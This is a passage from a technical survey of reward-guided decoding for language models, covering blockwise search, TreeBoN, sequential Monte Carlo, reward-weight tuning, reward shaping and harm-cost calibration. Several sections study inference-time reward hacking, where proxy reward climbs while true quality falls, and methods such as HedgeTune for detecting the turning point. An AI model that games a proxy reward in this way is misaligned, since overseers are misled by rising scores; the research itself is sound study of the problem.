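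In an illustration by Quamar and colleagues, the prompt asks for a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to leave school. With three samples per block, the decoder chooses an opening that begins "School feels useless now". With six samples for the first block, it chooses "I'm proud you spoke up", which the reward model scores higher, and the final answer is also better.

The main experiments covered eight models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks, with 300 prompts each. GPT-4.1 compared each model's steered answers with its unsteered ones. The decaying schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-K with the same budget in 31 of 32 comparisons. The advantage was sometimes only a point or two, as for DeepSeek-7B on HH-RLHF (77.0 against 75.7 per cent), but it was large in other cases, such as Mistral-7B on GSM-8K school mathematics problems (77.2 against 53.7 per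 cent).

This seems to contradict Mudgal and colleagues, who found that best-of-K did better than blockwise decoding on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the two studies hold different things constant. Quamar and colleagues give each method the same amount of generated text, which lets the blockwise decoder choose more often and steer more strongly. Mudgal and colleagues compare methods at the same divergence from the frozen model, where best-of-K needs many more samples. A builder with a fixed computing budget will therefore tend to prefer blockwise decoding, while one who cares most about staying near the frozen model will tend to prefer best-of-K.

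Quamar and colleagues also tried a uniform schedule and one that grows towards the end, and report that decay does best and growth worst. Their detailed results for DeepSeek-7B only partly match this ranking. On harmlessness, the average reward was 0.23 with decay, 0.20 with the uniform schedule and 0.22 with growth. On mathematics it was 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, and best-of-K also reached 0.31. Too steep a decay worsens results because it leaves almost no candidates to choose from in later blocks. The best results came from multiplying the number of samples by 0.4 to 0.6 at each new block.

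On harmlessness, the decaying schedule also lowered perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a separate language model, from 34.8 for best-of-K to 10.7. But adjacent sentences were less similar in meaning (0.32 against 0.41), and the wording was less varied (0.70 against 0.77). Low perplexity can mean predictable text as well as fluent text, so these numbers don't establish that the blocks fit together better.

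### TreeBoN: keeping several partial answers

A decoder that keeps only one block can't return to an opening it rejected. TreeBoN, the method of Qiu and colleagues, avoids committing so early by carrying many partial answers at once. With 128 candidates, a limit of 384 tokens and four layers, it works as follows:

1. Draw 128 openings of 96 tokens from the frozen model.
2. Score them and keep the best 32.
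3. Draw four continuations of 96 tokens for each, which makes 128 longer prefixes.
4. Repeat the selection and continuation until the fourth layer is complete.
5. Score the 128 finished answers with the reward model and return the best.

This generates the same number of tokens as best-of-128. To score partial answers, Qiu and colleagues use a DPO-tuned model and the model it started from. For each token, they take the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the untuned one. With a perfectly trained DPO model, the sum of these logs would rank prefixes by their soft value. Qiu and colleagues instead weight each token by one over its position, so early tokens count most. The weighting made little difference in a direct test on AlpacaFarm at 384 tokens, where the weighted sum won 62.1 per cent of comparisons with best-of-128 and the plain sum won 61.5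 per cent. Using only the tuned model's log-probability won 21.7 per cent, probably because that score mostly favours predictable text.

Frozen models and scorers were all based on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's answers with those of best-of-128 on 100 prompts from each of four collections. These are the average win rates over the four, for two different DPO-tuned scorers:

| Scorer | 192 tokens | 384 tokens | 576 tokens | 768 tokens |
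|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's DPO model | 63% | 63% | 59% | 57% |
| The other DPO model | 62% | 57% | 53% | 50% |

The advantage shrinks with both scorers as the token limit rises, and with the second scorer it is gone at 768 tokens. This happens even though the layers lengthen with the answers, so each choice involves more text. On GSM8K the gains were less regular. At 576 tokens, TreeBoN with the second scorer solved 73 per cent of problems and best-of-128 solved 64 per cent. At 192 tokens, TreeBoN with the Salesforce scorer solved 51 per cent and best-of-128 solved 58 per cent.

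With eight candidates and about 6 per cent of the computation, TreeBoN won 54.5 per cent of comparisons with best-of-128 at 384 tokens, but the lead is uncertain because the margin of error is 2.9 points.

### Weak-to-strong search: a small pair of models as the scorer

The TreeBoN scorer is as large as the model it steers. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) computes the same log-ratio from a small tuned model and its untuned version, and uses it to steer a much larger model. At each step, the decoder samples several continuations of each partial answer from the large model, scores them with the small pair and keeps the best few. If it keeps only one partial answer and places no limit on continuation length, the procedure becomes best-of-K.

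The method needs only samples from the large model, not its probabilities, so the small models can use a different vocabulary. Sampling also replaces the KL penalty, since the scorer can choose only among texts the large model proposed. The scores are also approximate because they estimate how good an answer would be if the small model wrote it, and the large model may continue differently.

In the first experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and used it to steer models of up to 8 billion. They kept four partial answers, sampled four continuations of each, and chose among them every five tokens. On summaries of Reddit posts, this beat best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning, a token-level method that adds the log-ratio between the tuned and untuned GPT-2 to the large model's next-token scores. On positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better where the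 small and large models shared a vocabulary, after the researchers had picked its best strength from five values.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing a single word, such as "hate" to "love", is often enough for a review, whereas a summary depends on longer stretches. Their tests of block length fit this, since shorter blocks worked better for reviews and a middling length worked best for summaries. Reviews also improved when the decoder kept one partial answer and drew 16 continuations, while summaries improved when it kept eight and drew two for each. The right unit therefore depends on how soon the scorer can detect the quality it measures, and CD's finding that smaller blocks do worse needn't hold for every task.

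Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, with a correction for length. They used existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models as guides, and the tuned models in these pairs won only about 10 per cent of the time. Guidance raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent, and that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is available only through a paid interface, from 16.0 to 20.1 per cent. These gains are modest, but the Llama result is one of the few in this literature for a model with far more than 8 billion parameters.

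### Sequential Monte Carlo: sampling from the target

The search methods so far try to find an answer with a high reward. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) carries a group of partial answers along as they do, but it aims to sample from a chosen distribution. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes three operations:

1. Extend every partial answer with newly sampled text.
2. Multiply each one's weight by a correction that accounts for the difference between the target and the model that wrote the text.
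3. When a few answers hold most of the weight, draw a new group at random in proportion to the weights, and make all weights equal again.

The third operation depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. If four partial answers have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the effective sample size is 2.9. After a new draw, the first has two copies on average and the last two have half a copy each. Unlike TreeBoN, SMC gives weaker answers some chance of surviving, but a strong one can still be dropped by chance.

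*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to reward-guided decoding. Its target multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by a reward factor at each point in the answer. If the only factor comes at the end and equals exp(λ · r(y)), the target is p*, the exact target from earlier.

The simplest version weights a prefix by the reward factors accumulated so far and ignores everything still to come. In the example with tokens A and B, both prefixes would have equal weight until the last token. The lookahead version multiplies the weight by the average of the future reward factors, which in this case is W(s), so it matches the exact target at every step. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that this weight is the best possible prediction of the finished answer's weight, measured by squared error.

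They estimate the average by letting the model continue each prefix a few times. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy with few continuations. After token A at λ = 2, the exact value is 27.3. An estimate from two sampled continuations would be 54.6 a quarter of the time, 27.3 half the time and 0.02 the remaining quarter, when both end badly.

Computing lookahead for every partial answer would be slow, so the working algorithm uses it selectively. It runs 16 partial answers, weights them by the rewards so far and draws a new group from them when the effective sample size gets too small. It then redraws the last block of each low-reward duplicate in the new group and uses lookahead with two continuations to decide whether to accept the new version. The two stages use different targets, and both sharpen the frozen model's distribution as well as adding the reward, so the exact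 match proved for lookahead doesn't apply to the algorithm that the researchers tested.

They tested it on three 7-billion-parameter models. For mathematics and science it used blocks of 512 tokens and process reward models, which estimate, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) puts it, the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. For programming it used blocks of 64 tokens, and the reward came from running unit tests and checking the syntax. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by the frozen model alone, by SMC with prefix rewards only, and by the full method:

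| Model | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (Python) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 71.0 / 79.0 | 32.9 / 78.7 / 87.8 | 27.8 / 32.3 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 75.6 / 78.2 | 32.9 / 75.0 / 85.4 | 27.8 / 38.4 / 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 36.2 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 41.5 / 62.8 / 78.1 | 33.3 / 38.8 / 42.4 |

The full method beat the prefix-only version in all nine cases, by 2.6 to 15.3 points. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the lookahead, but the prefix-only version also lacks the step that redraws weak blocks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Their best-of-K baseline picked the answer with the highest probability under the frozen model, not the one with the highest reward, so its lower scores are weak evidence of how best-of-K performs when a reward picks the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, lowering the temperature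 alone scored 43.0 per cent, slightly better than the full method.

On 82 of the programming tasks, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues increased the group of partial answers from 2 to 128. The prefix-only version stopped improving at 73 per cent with about 16 partial answers, while the full method reached 94 per cent at roughly 144,000 tokens per problem. Unit tests make this task unusually favourable. If the same tests guided the search and marked the result, the score measures how often the search finds a program that passes tests it could run along the way.

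### What longer units leave in place

Comparing longer pieces of text reduces the effect of random scoring errors, but it doesn't correct a scorer that consistently prefers the wrong thing. In the length experiment, where the aim was longer answers, steering by block with K = 6 made answers about as long as best-of-50 did. The same efficiency would have been a fault if a reward model had favored length by accident. Mudgal and colleagues found a case of this kind when steering for helpfulness and harmlessness, where picking blocks by that reward alone also made the answers longer.

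Scores can be unreliable for complete answers too. Qiu and colleagues replaced the reward model in best-of-128 with the plain DPO log-ratio and had GPT-4 compare the results with ordinary best-of-128. The DPO version won 65 per cent of the time at a limit of 192 tokens, but only 39 per cent at 768. Both versions chose among complete answers, so the decline can't come from scoring unfinished text. Weighting early tokens more heavily kept the win rate between 52 and 59 per cent at all four lengths, which suggests that the plain log-ratio becomes less reliable as it adds up more tokens. When the log-ratio came from the Salesforce model instead, the win rate fell less, from 62 to 55 per cent.

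On GSM-8K, Pythia-6.9B was the only model in the Adaptive Blockwise Search experiments to do worse with blocks than with best-of-K, and its win rate over unsteered answers was only 19 per cent. Quamar and colleagues suspect that reward models score long chains of reasoning poorly. The frozen model may be an equal cause, because all sampling methods can choose only among texts that it writes. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, sixteen complete answers contain a correct one only 15 per cent of the time. Choosing by blocks raises or lowers those odds depending on whether the scorer keeps or rejects promising starts.

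## Setting the strength of the reward

Choosing among longer units of text gives scoring errors fewer chances to affect an answer. How much harm each error does depends on the reward weight λ. In an invented example, a sampling decoder has three candidate tokens at one step. The frozen model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the scorer rates them 0, 0.5 and 3. The third token is junk, such as a scrap of web code in the middle of a sentence, and should have been rated 0.

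| λ | Chance of the junk token | Chance that a 128-token answer stays clean | Average score | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 94% | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 77% | 0.287 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 15% | 37% | 0.610 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.02% | 2.263 | 0.071 |

If a junk token is available at one step in 20, a 128-token answer has about 6.4 such steps. At λ = 1 the decoder has an 85.4 per cent chance of avoiding the junk token at each of them, so the chance of a clean answer is 0.854^6.4, or about 0.37.

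A 3-point error multiplies the token's odds by 4.5 at λ = 0.5, by 20 at λ = 1 and by 403 at λ = 2. Over-steering happens because this factor grows exponentially with λ, until even a token to which the frozen model gives almost no probability becomes the most likely choice. The average score keeps rising with λ, so a builder who watched only the score would keep raising λ, even though the real worth peaks just below λ = 1. A greedy decoder gives less warning because it switches abruptly, from the first token at weights up to 1.41 to the junk token at 1.42 and above.

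A shortlist limits the damage. A shortlist of two would exclude the junk token, and at λ = 2 the decoder would choose almost evenly between the other two. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow a developer's standing instructions, applies its learned reward only to tokens that are already plausible under the base model, so that steering doesn't override the model's fluency.

A top-k shortlist selects tokens by rank, however improbable the lower-ranked ones are. If the frozen model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the remaining 0.01 equally, a shortlist of ten includes them all. At λ = 2, a reward that is 3 points too high for one of the nine raises its probability from 0.1 per cent to 31 per cent. A cutoff on probability would prevent this. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such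 as 0.95, and here it would keep only the first token.

The clean-answer figures are also optimistic because they treat every step as independent. Once a junk token is in the prefix, the frozen model continues from it and may write more junk. The reward model, whose scores for prefixes are already unreliable, must then rate text unlike anything in its training data. If junk were among the candidates at 1 step in 5 after the first junk token, instead of 1 in 20, the next one at λ = 1 would arrive after about 34 tokens on average instead of 137.

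*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports this kind of compounding for a different form of guidance, which pushes a model away from the predictions of a weaker reference. When the model only scored multiple-choice options, guidance helped over a wide range of strengths and worked best near 0.5. When the model generated its own text, the useful range narrowed to between 0.2 and 0.3, and accuracy fell steeply above that. To address this, the paper reduces the strength as the probability gap between the two most likely tokens widens, so guidance applies at full strength only when they are close. With this adjustment, guidance still helped at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, where a fixed strength was too high. The adjustment would give less protection when the frozen model gives two good tokens similar probabilities and the scorer overrates a third.

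Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use steering to find a reward model's scoring errors. They steer a model that writes good answers towards ones the reward model scores too low, and a model that writes bad answers towards ones it scores too high. Steering by the reward alone can produce incoherent text, so they add a term for the model's own probability of each token. For good answers, this method found more scoring errors than random edits or prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes. The errors occurred in readable text made of likely tokens, so neither a shortlist nor a fluency term would have excluded them.

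### The ARGS weight sweep

As the reward weight λ increased in the ARGS experiments, the average reward rose and then fell, and coherence dropped at large weights. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward. Wording was generally more varied than under greedy decoding.

At λ = 1.5, the weight selected for LLaMA-7B, steering raised the fine-tuned model's average reward from 5.73 to 6.87, while coherence fell from 0.544 to 0.526. For the original model, both rose, reward from 3.98 to 5.03 and coherence from 0.426 to 0.456.

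Single answers can look worse than these averages. One prompt asked which materials to look for in a light, weather-resistant winter glove. The greedy decoder replied that it didn't understand the question. ARGS, at the selected weight of 1.5, recommended leather and then wrote seven sentences in a row that began "They are also", three of which praised the gloves' durability. Each compliment probably raised the reward for the text so far, and looking only one token ahead does nothing to stop the repetition. This fits the short-term explanation. But the reward would also fall at high weights if junk tokens spoiled the rest of the answer or if the scorer undervalued risky openings, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

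A published weight is also hard to reuse. If one reward model's scores are twice as large as another's, it needs half the λ for the same effect. Khanov and colleagues used 2 instead of 1.5 for a different family of models. A more useful number to compare is λ times the typical spread of scores among the candidates. If the spread is 0.5 and λ is 1.5, a typical difference in score changes the odds between two candidates by a factor of 2.1.

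### When the reward rises and quality falls

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish the proxy reward, which the decoder uses, from the true reward, which represents the quality people want. Increasing a method's strength, such as K in best-of-K, normally raises both the proxy reward and the divergence from the frozen model. They define inference-time reward hacking as the case where, beyond a strength they call the hacking threshold, the true reward stays below its value at that threshold while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising.

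They trace the problem to the same selection effect that makes ARGS pick overrated tokens. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The risk of picking an overrated answer grows with the number of answers to choose from.

If a decoder sampled exactly from the target distribution p*, a small increase in λ would change the average true reward in proportion to the covariance between true and proxy reward across the answers it already produces. More steering therefore helps as long as the higher-scoring answers among these tend to be better, and hacking begins when they no longer do. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for soft best-of-K, which draws K answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).

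As an invented example, suppose an answer's true worth equals its rank under the reward model, from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer to 1 for the highest, except that answers in the top 5 per cent are worthless. The average true worth of the answer that best-of-K returns is then:

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true worth | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The hacking threshold is K = 4. At K = 50 the decoder nearly always finds one of the overrated answers and returns it.

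Theorem 1 in the paper, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", gives a condition for curves of this shape. Increasing the strength must shift probability steadily towards higher-scoring answers, as it does in best-of-K. The average true reward then changes direction at most once. It can always rise, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or always fall, so the theorem doesn't make hacking inevitable.

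It is also too broad, because it covers every true reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if the reward model ranks it between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-K then averages 0.21 at K = 1, 0.26 at K = 2, 0.12 at K = 10 and 0.40 at K = 50, so the curve changes direction twice. The best-of-K curve is certain to change direction at most once if quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises.

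### Finding the turning point

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the hacking threshold, works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers and give each one two scores, the proxy reward and a more trustworthy rating from a stronger judge or a costlier reward model.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank, a number u between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial strength, estimate how a small increase would change the average true reward.
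4. Adjust the strength until this change is zero.

For best-of-K, the condition in step 4 is that r(u) · (1 + K · log u) · u^(K−1) integrates to zero over all ranks u from 0 to 1, where r(u) is the true reward of the answer at rank u. In the example with the worthless top 5 per cent, this gives K = 3.94, which rounds to 4. If quality falls and then rises as K increases, the condition also holds at the worst K, so a builder should check the true reward on both sides of the result.

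The algorithm needs trustworthy ratings only once, for calibration, and works without access to the language model. If those ratings come from a stronger judge that shares the reward model's mistakes, the threshold will be too high.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-K with a random number of samples. It generates one answer plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then returns the answer with the highest reward. Unlike K, μ need not be a whole number, so the strength can change in small steps, and a developer can try different strengths without tuning a new model for each. When the rewards are ranks, the method comes very close to the exact target distribution. Its divergence from the frozen model is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible at the same average reward. This result applies to ranks, but the target for the raw rewards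 can differ if a few answers score far above the rest.

Their first experiment used 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt from the language model Pythia-1.4B. They deliberately distorted the proxy so that, among its highest-scoring answers, a higher score meant lower quality. As K grew, the true reward rose and then fell for both best-of-K and Best-of-Poisson. Even when only the top 5 per cent of scores were misleading, soft best-of-K with a tuned λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-K from roughly K = 50 onwards.

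The second experiment was more realistic. An established reward model supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. Small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, learned from these pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When reward hacking appeared, tuning the steering strength reached the peak true reward and avoided the decline. When the proxy was at odds with the true reward at every strength, the best choice was not to steer. The true reward in this experiment was also a model. Both experiments chose among finished answers, so they don't show that the true reward would change direction only once as a token-level decoder steers more strongly.

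Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots, using 75 candidates per choice and four weights. No single weight was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the improvement modest.

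*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the reward score instead of its strength. It trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, treats poor predictions as a sign that an answer is unusual, and subtracts a penalty from the reward of unusual answers. In its tests, ordinary best-of-K improved and then got worse as the number of samples grew, while the penalised version kept improving.

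### Too little steering, and a reward that corrects for it

A reward that is too weak can leave the frozen model's preference in place. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a political question that the frozen model answers with a slant 90 per cent of the time and neutrally 10 per cent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At λ = 1, the steered model still gives the slanted answer 77 per cent of the time and the neutral one 23 per cent. As in the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 2, the reward ranks the answers correctly but is too weak to outweigh the frozen model's nine-to-one preference.

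If the scorer instead reports 0 and 3, the neutral answer's probability rises from 0.23 to 0.69 and the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. With two answers, this is the same as tripling λ. Whether it is an improvement depends on how we interpret the frozen model's preference. Under the earlier objective J, which penalises every departure from the frozen model, the original split of 0.77 to 0.23 is optimal. Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the frozen model's preference as a bias to overcome, and penalise departing from it only because large departures lead to reward hacking and incoherent text.

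They model the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first player chooses any reward between 0 and a limit B, and the decoder responds with the best distribution for that reward. Theorem 1 in their paper says that the best reward for the user is all or nothing:

- B for every answer whose original reward is above a threshold m;
- 0 for every answer below it.

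The threshold m must equal the average original reward of the answers the decoder writes once the threshold is applied. Raising one answer's reward takes probability from all the others, which increases this average only if that answer's original reward is above it. In the political example with B = 3 and λ = 1, the average is 1.69. The neutral answer's original reward of 2 is above the average, so its new reward is 3, while the slanted answer's original reward of 1 is below it, so its new reward is 0.

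With more answers, the rule usually rewards several of them. In an example with five, it gave the user an average of 1.39, compared with 1.06 when only the best answer got the full reward. That answer was so improbable under the frozen model that rewarding it alone achieved little. To find the threshold m for a prompt, the method samples a few answers from the frozen model and solves one equation by repeatedly halving an interval. Since a small scoring error near the threshold could change a reward from 0 to B, the practical version replaces the jump with a smooth curve, B · σ(α · (r − m)), where α sets the steepness.

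The limit B protects against over-steering. In the three-token illustration, capping all scores at 1 would cut the junk token's chance at λ = 2 from 73 to 5 per cent and leave the second token's score of 0.5 unchanged. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that for an answer of at most T tokens, the divergence from the frozen model is at most λ · T · B. This bound is very loose. With λ = 0.5, B = 2 and T = 128, it is 128, more than ten times the level at which Mudgal and colleagues expect overfitting. It shows how λ and B trade off, but a builder can't use it to find safe values.

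The researchers ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B at weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 of the answers with unsteered ones. At 0.5 they saw no reward hacking. At higher weights the average reward kept rising, while the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied dropped below 40 per cent. Capping the reward for each token lowered the average reward but raised the share of wins and ties at the larger weights, and a cap of 2 eliminated the hacking. Khanov and colleagues saw the reward itself fall at high weights, which is a visible sign of trouble, but here the problem showed up only in GPT-4's comparisons.

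For the main comparison, the researchers fixed λ at the best value for plain ARGS before reward hacking or over-steering set in. They used HH-RLHF and SHP, a set of Reddit posts with preferred replies, and compared the shaped rewards with the originals:

| Frozen model and prompts | Reward, unsteered | Reward, ARGS | Reward, ARGS with shaping | Shaping wins or ties against plain ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
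| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

Shaping also improved CD on Qwen3-8B, from 3.09 to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and from 3.10 to 3.37 on SHP. There is no such comparison for the Llama model, because plain CD didn't improve on it. Diversity and coherence barely changed. The win-or-tie rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons were ties. If GPT-4 called 30 per cent of them ties, two equally good methods would each score 65 per cent.

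Other tests suggest that the gains from shaping don't come from exploiting one reward model. When a different reward model judged the answers, shaping still beat plain ARGS or CD in all three tests, though by only 0.06 in one. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores hardly changed shaping's results. On Gemma-2-27B, one of the larger models in this literature, ARGS raised the average reward from −7.74 to −6.80, and shaping to −6.31.

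The choice of threshold also matters. In the SHP test with CD, setting the threshold at the average reward of the frozen model's answers gave 3.18, while the calculated threshold gave 3.37. Simply capping the rewards gave 2.96, below the 3.10 of plain CD, because it made the best answers indistinguishable from merely acceptable ones.

The optimality proof covers whole answers, however, so it does not directly apply to the ARGS version, which calculates a new threshold at every token from the ten candidates. This version also adds an end marker to each candidate so that the reward model scores it as a finished answer. Widening the shortlist from 10 to 20 tokens left plain ARGS's reward almost unchanged (3.23 and 3.20) and raised the shaped version's from 3.33 to 3.40, but it nearly doubled the time per answer for both.

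### A router that sets the strength at each token

Even a well-chosen weight may suit some tasks and tokens better than others. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *TARo* for GenARM, whose scorer is a language model. They weight the frozen model's logits by 1 − α and the scorer's by α. At their sampling temperature of 0.5, α = 0.5 is equivalent to a reward weight of λ = 1. The best α varied widely between mathematics problems and general instructions, and between model families. At α = 0.5, the steered model sometimes did worse than the frozen model alone.

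TARo replaces the fixed α with a router, a small neural network that reads both models' logits at each step and outputs an α between 0 and 1 for the next token. The router is trained on worked mathematics and general instructions, without labeled values of α, to increase the probability that the mixture gives the reference text. The reward model is trained on pairs of next steps in a mathematical solution, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same correct beginning.

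On 500 mathematics problems, medical questions and general instructions, the scores were:

| Frozen model | Method | Mathematics | Medicine | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| | GenARM, α = 0.5 | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| | TARo | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | Unsteered | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| | GenARM, α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
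| | TARo | 64.8 | 9.8 | 21.6 |

The first two columns of scores give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a win rate corrected for length. TARo matched or beat the fixed mixture everywhere, but on Qwen it scored 12 points below the unsteered model on instructions. A good router would have barely steered the frozen model there, because the reward model alone had a win rate of only 4.5 per cent. So the router reduces over-steering but does not prevent it. The comparison also fixes GenARM at α = 0.5, although Rai and colleagues show that its best setting depends on the task, so some of TARo's lead may come from a poor choice of α.

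Choosing α at each token did help. In a separate test, a token-level router solved 49.6 per cent of the mathematics problems, while a router that chose one α for the whole answer solved 33.2 per cent. The reward model had most influence on words that organise a solution, such as "Step" and "cases", and least on words from the problem itself, such as "students". Rai and colleagues also used the trained routers with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B without retraining. The steered models beat both the unsteered models and GenARM on mathematics, with smaller gains on medicine.

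### Setting the price of harm

Chittepu and colleagues address a different trade-off, between a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. Their method, LARA, steers by

r(y) − ν · c(y),

where c(y) is the harm that a second model estimates and ν is the price of a unit of harm. (They write λ for this price.) Builders usually set such a price by hand. LARA instead starts from a limit on the average cost and finds the lowest ν that meets it.

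A binary search can find the ν at which the average cost equals the limit, because the average cost under the whole-answer target distribution never rises as ν increases. To estimate the average cost at any ν, the builder samples several answers from the frozen model for a small set of prompts, scores them for reward and cost, and weights them accordingly. For best-of-K, Chittepu and colleagues treat the calibrated ν as the solution to the constrained problem, though best-of-K only approximates the target distribution. For token-level methods such as ARGS, they call it a heuristic.

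They also prove that the estimate becomes accurate with enough prompts and enough answers per prompt. But if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the search covers prices up to 2, and λ is 1, the theorem applies only with several billion answers per prompt. Their tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B are better evidence. With best-of-K on questions designed to test safety, prices below the calibrated value broke the cost limit, while prices above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness. The pattern was the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

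The calibrated weight for Llama-3.2-3B was 0.6. With this weight, best-of-K gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods when separate reward and cost models scored 1,024 answers. When GPT-4o-mini scored them, the weight made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, which was 0.73, against 0.13 for the two separate models. Because GPT-4o-mini largely rated the two qualities together, its scores couldn't show a trade-off between them.

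CD-Q did best among the token-level methods, whereas CD had come last among the steered methods in Rashid and colleagues' comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues credit CD-Q's value function, which predicts the final reward, and fault how ARGS and PARGS score prefixes. But the two sets of tests also used different frozen models, rewards and reward strengths, so the reversal may be due as much to tuning as to the scorers.

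In LARA, the builder chooses the reward weight λ and has to recalibrate the cost penalty whenever λ changes, because λ affects which answers the decoder favours and therefore their average cost. The penalty may also be wrong if users' questions differ from those in the calibration set. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating it on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values, but they don't analyse how well this works.

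## Testing a guided decoder and tracing its failures

Tuning a reward weight requires a way to tell whether the text got better, but every common measure can improve while the text gets worse.

### What the usual measures miss

Average reward is the mean score a reward model gives to the finished answers. Its zero point is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raises average reward by about 20 per cent, from 5.73 to 6.87. A reward model that scored every answer 10 points higher would fit the training data equally well and steer decoding identically, but the same gain would then be about 7 per cent. Average rewards are therefore informative only as differences between methods scored by the same reward model.

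Diversity measures how little an answer repeats itself. Khanov and colleagues divide the number of distinct two-word sequences by the total number, do the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiply the three results. "They are also warm. They are also light." has 5 distinct pairs out of 7, 5 distinct triples out of 6 and no repeated four-word sequence, so it scores 5/7 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.60.

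A short, useless answer can score a perfect 1. One user wanted interview advice and had already mentioned call centres, restaurants and warehouses. The greedy decoder replied "What kind of work would you like to do?", which repeats no pair of words. ARGS gave practical advice but wrote "be sure to" three times, so it scored lower. On average, greedy ARGS scored 0.67, above ordinary greedy decoding at 0.62 but below the three other standard decoding rules tested, which scored between 0.78 and 0.82.

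Coherence, the cosine similarity between representations of the prompt and the answer, can miss repetition that stays on topic. Asked how to teach a child addition, a model using ARGS produced five consecutive sentences beginning "I think the best way to". Each reused a phrase from the one before, as the advice moved from practice problems to discussing them to asking questions.

Diversity and coherence are still worth measuring, because they take little compute and sometimes reveal problems that don't show up in the reward. In their paper on reward shaping, Wang, Lin and colleagues tried a version of CD that rescales each prompt's training rewards to a fixed range. On the Reddit questions in SHP, its reward was almost the same as plain CD's (3.09 against 3.10), but diversity fell from 0.77 to 0.69 and coherence from 0.65 to 0.61.

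KL divergence from the frozen model is useful only for decoders that sample. A greedy decoder always writes the same answer y, so its divergence from the model's sampling distribution is −log p(y). If each token has a probability of about 0.7, a 128-token answer gives a divergence of 46 even without a reward signal, far above the level of 10 at which Mudgal and colleagues expect overfitting.

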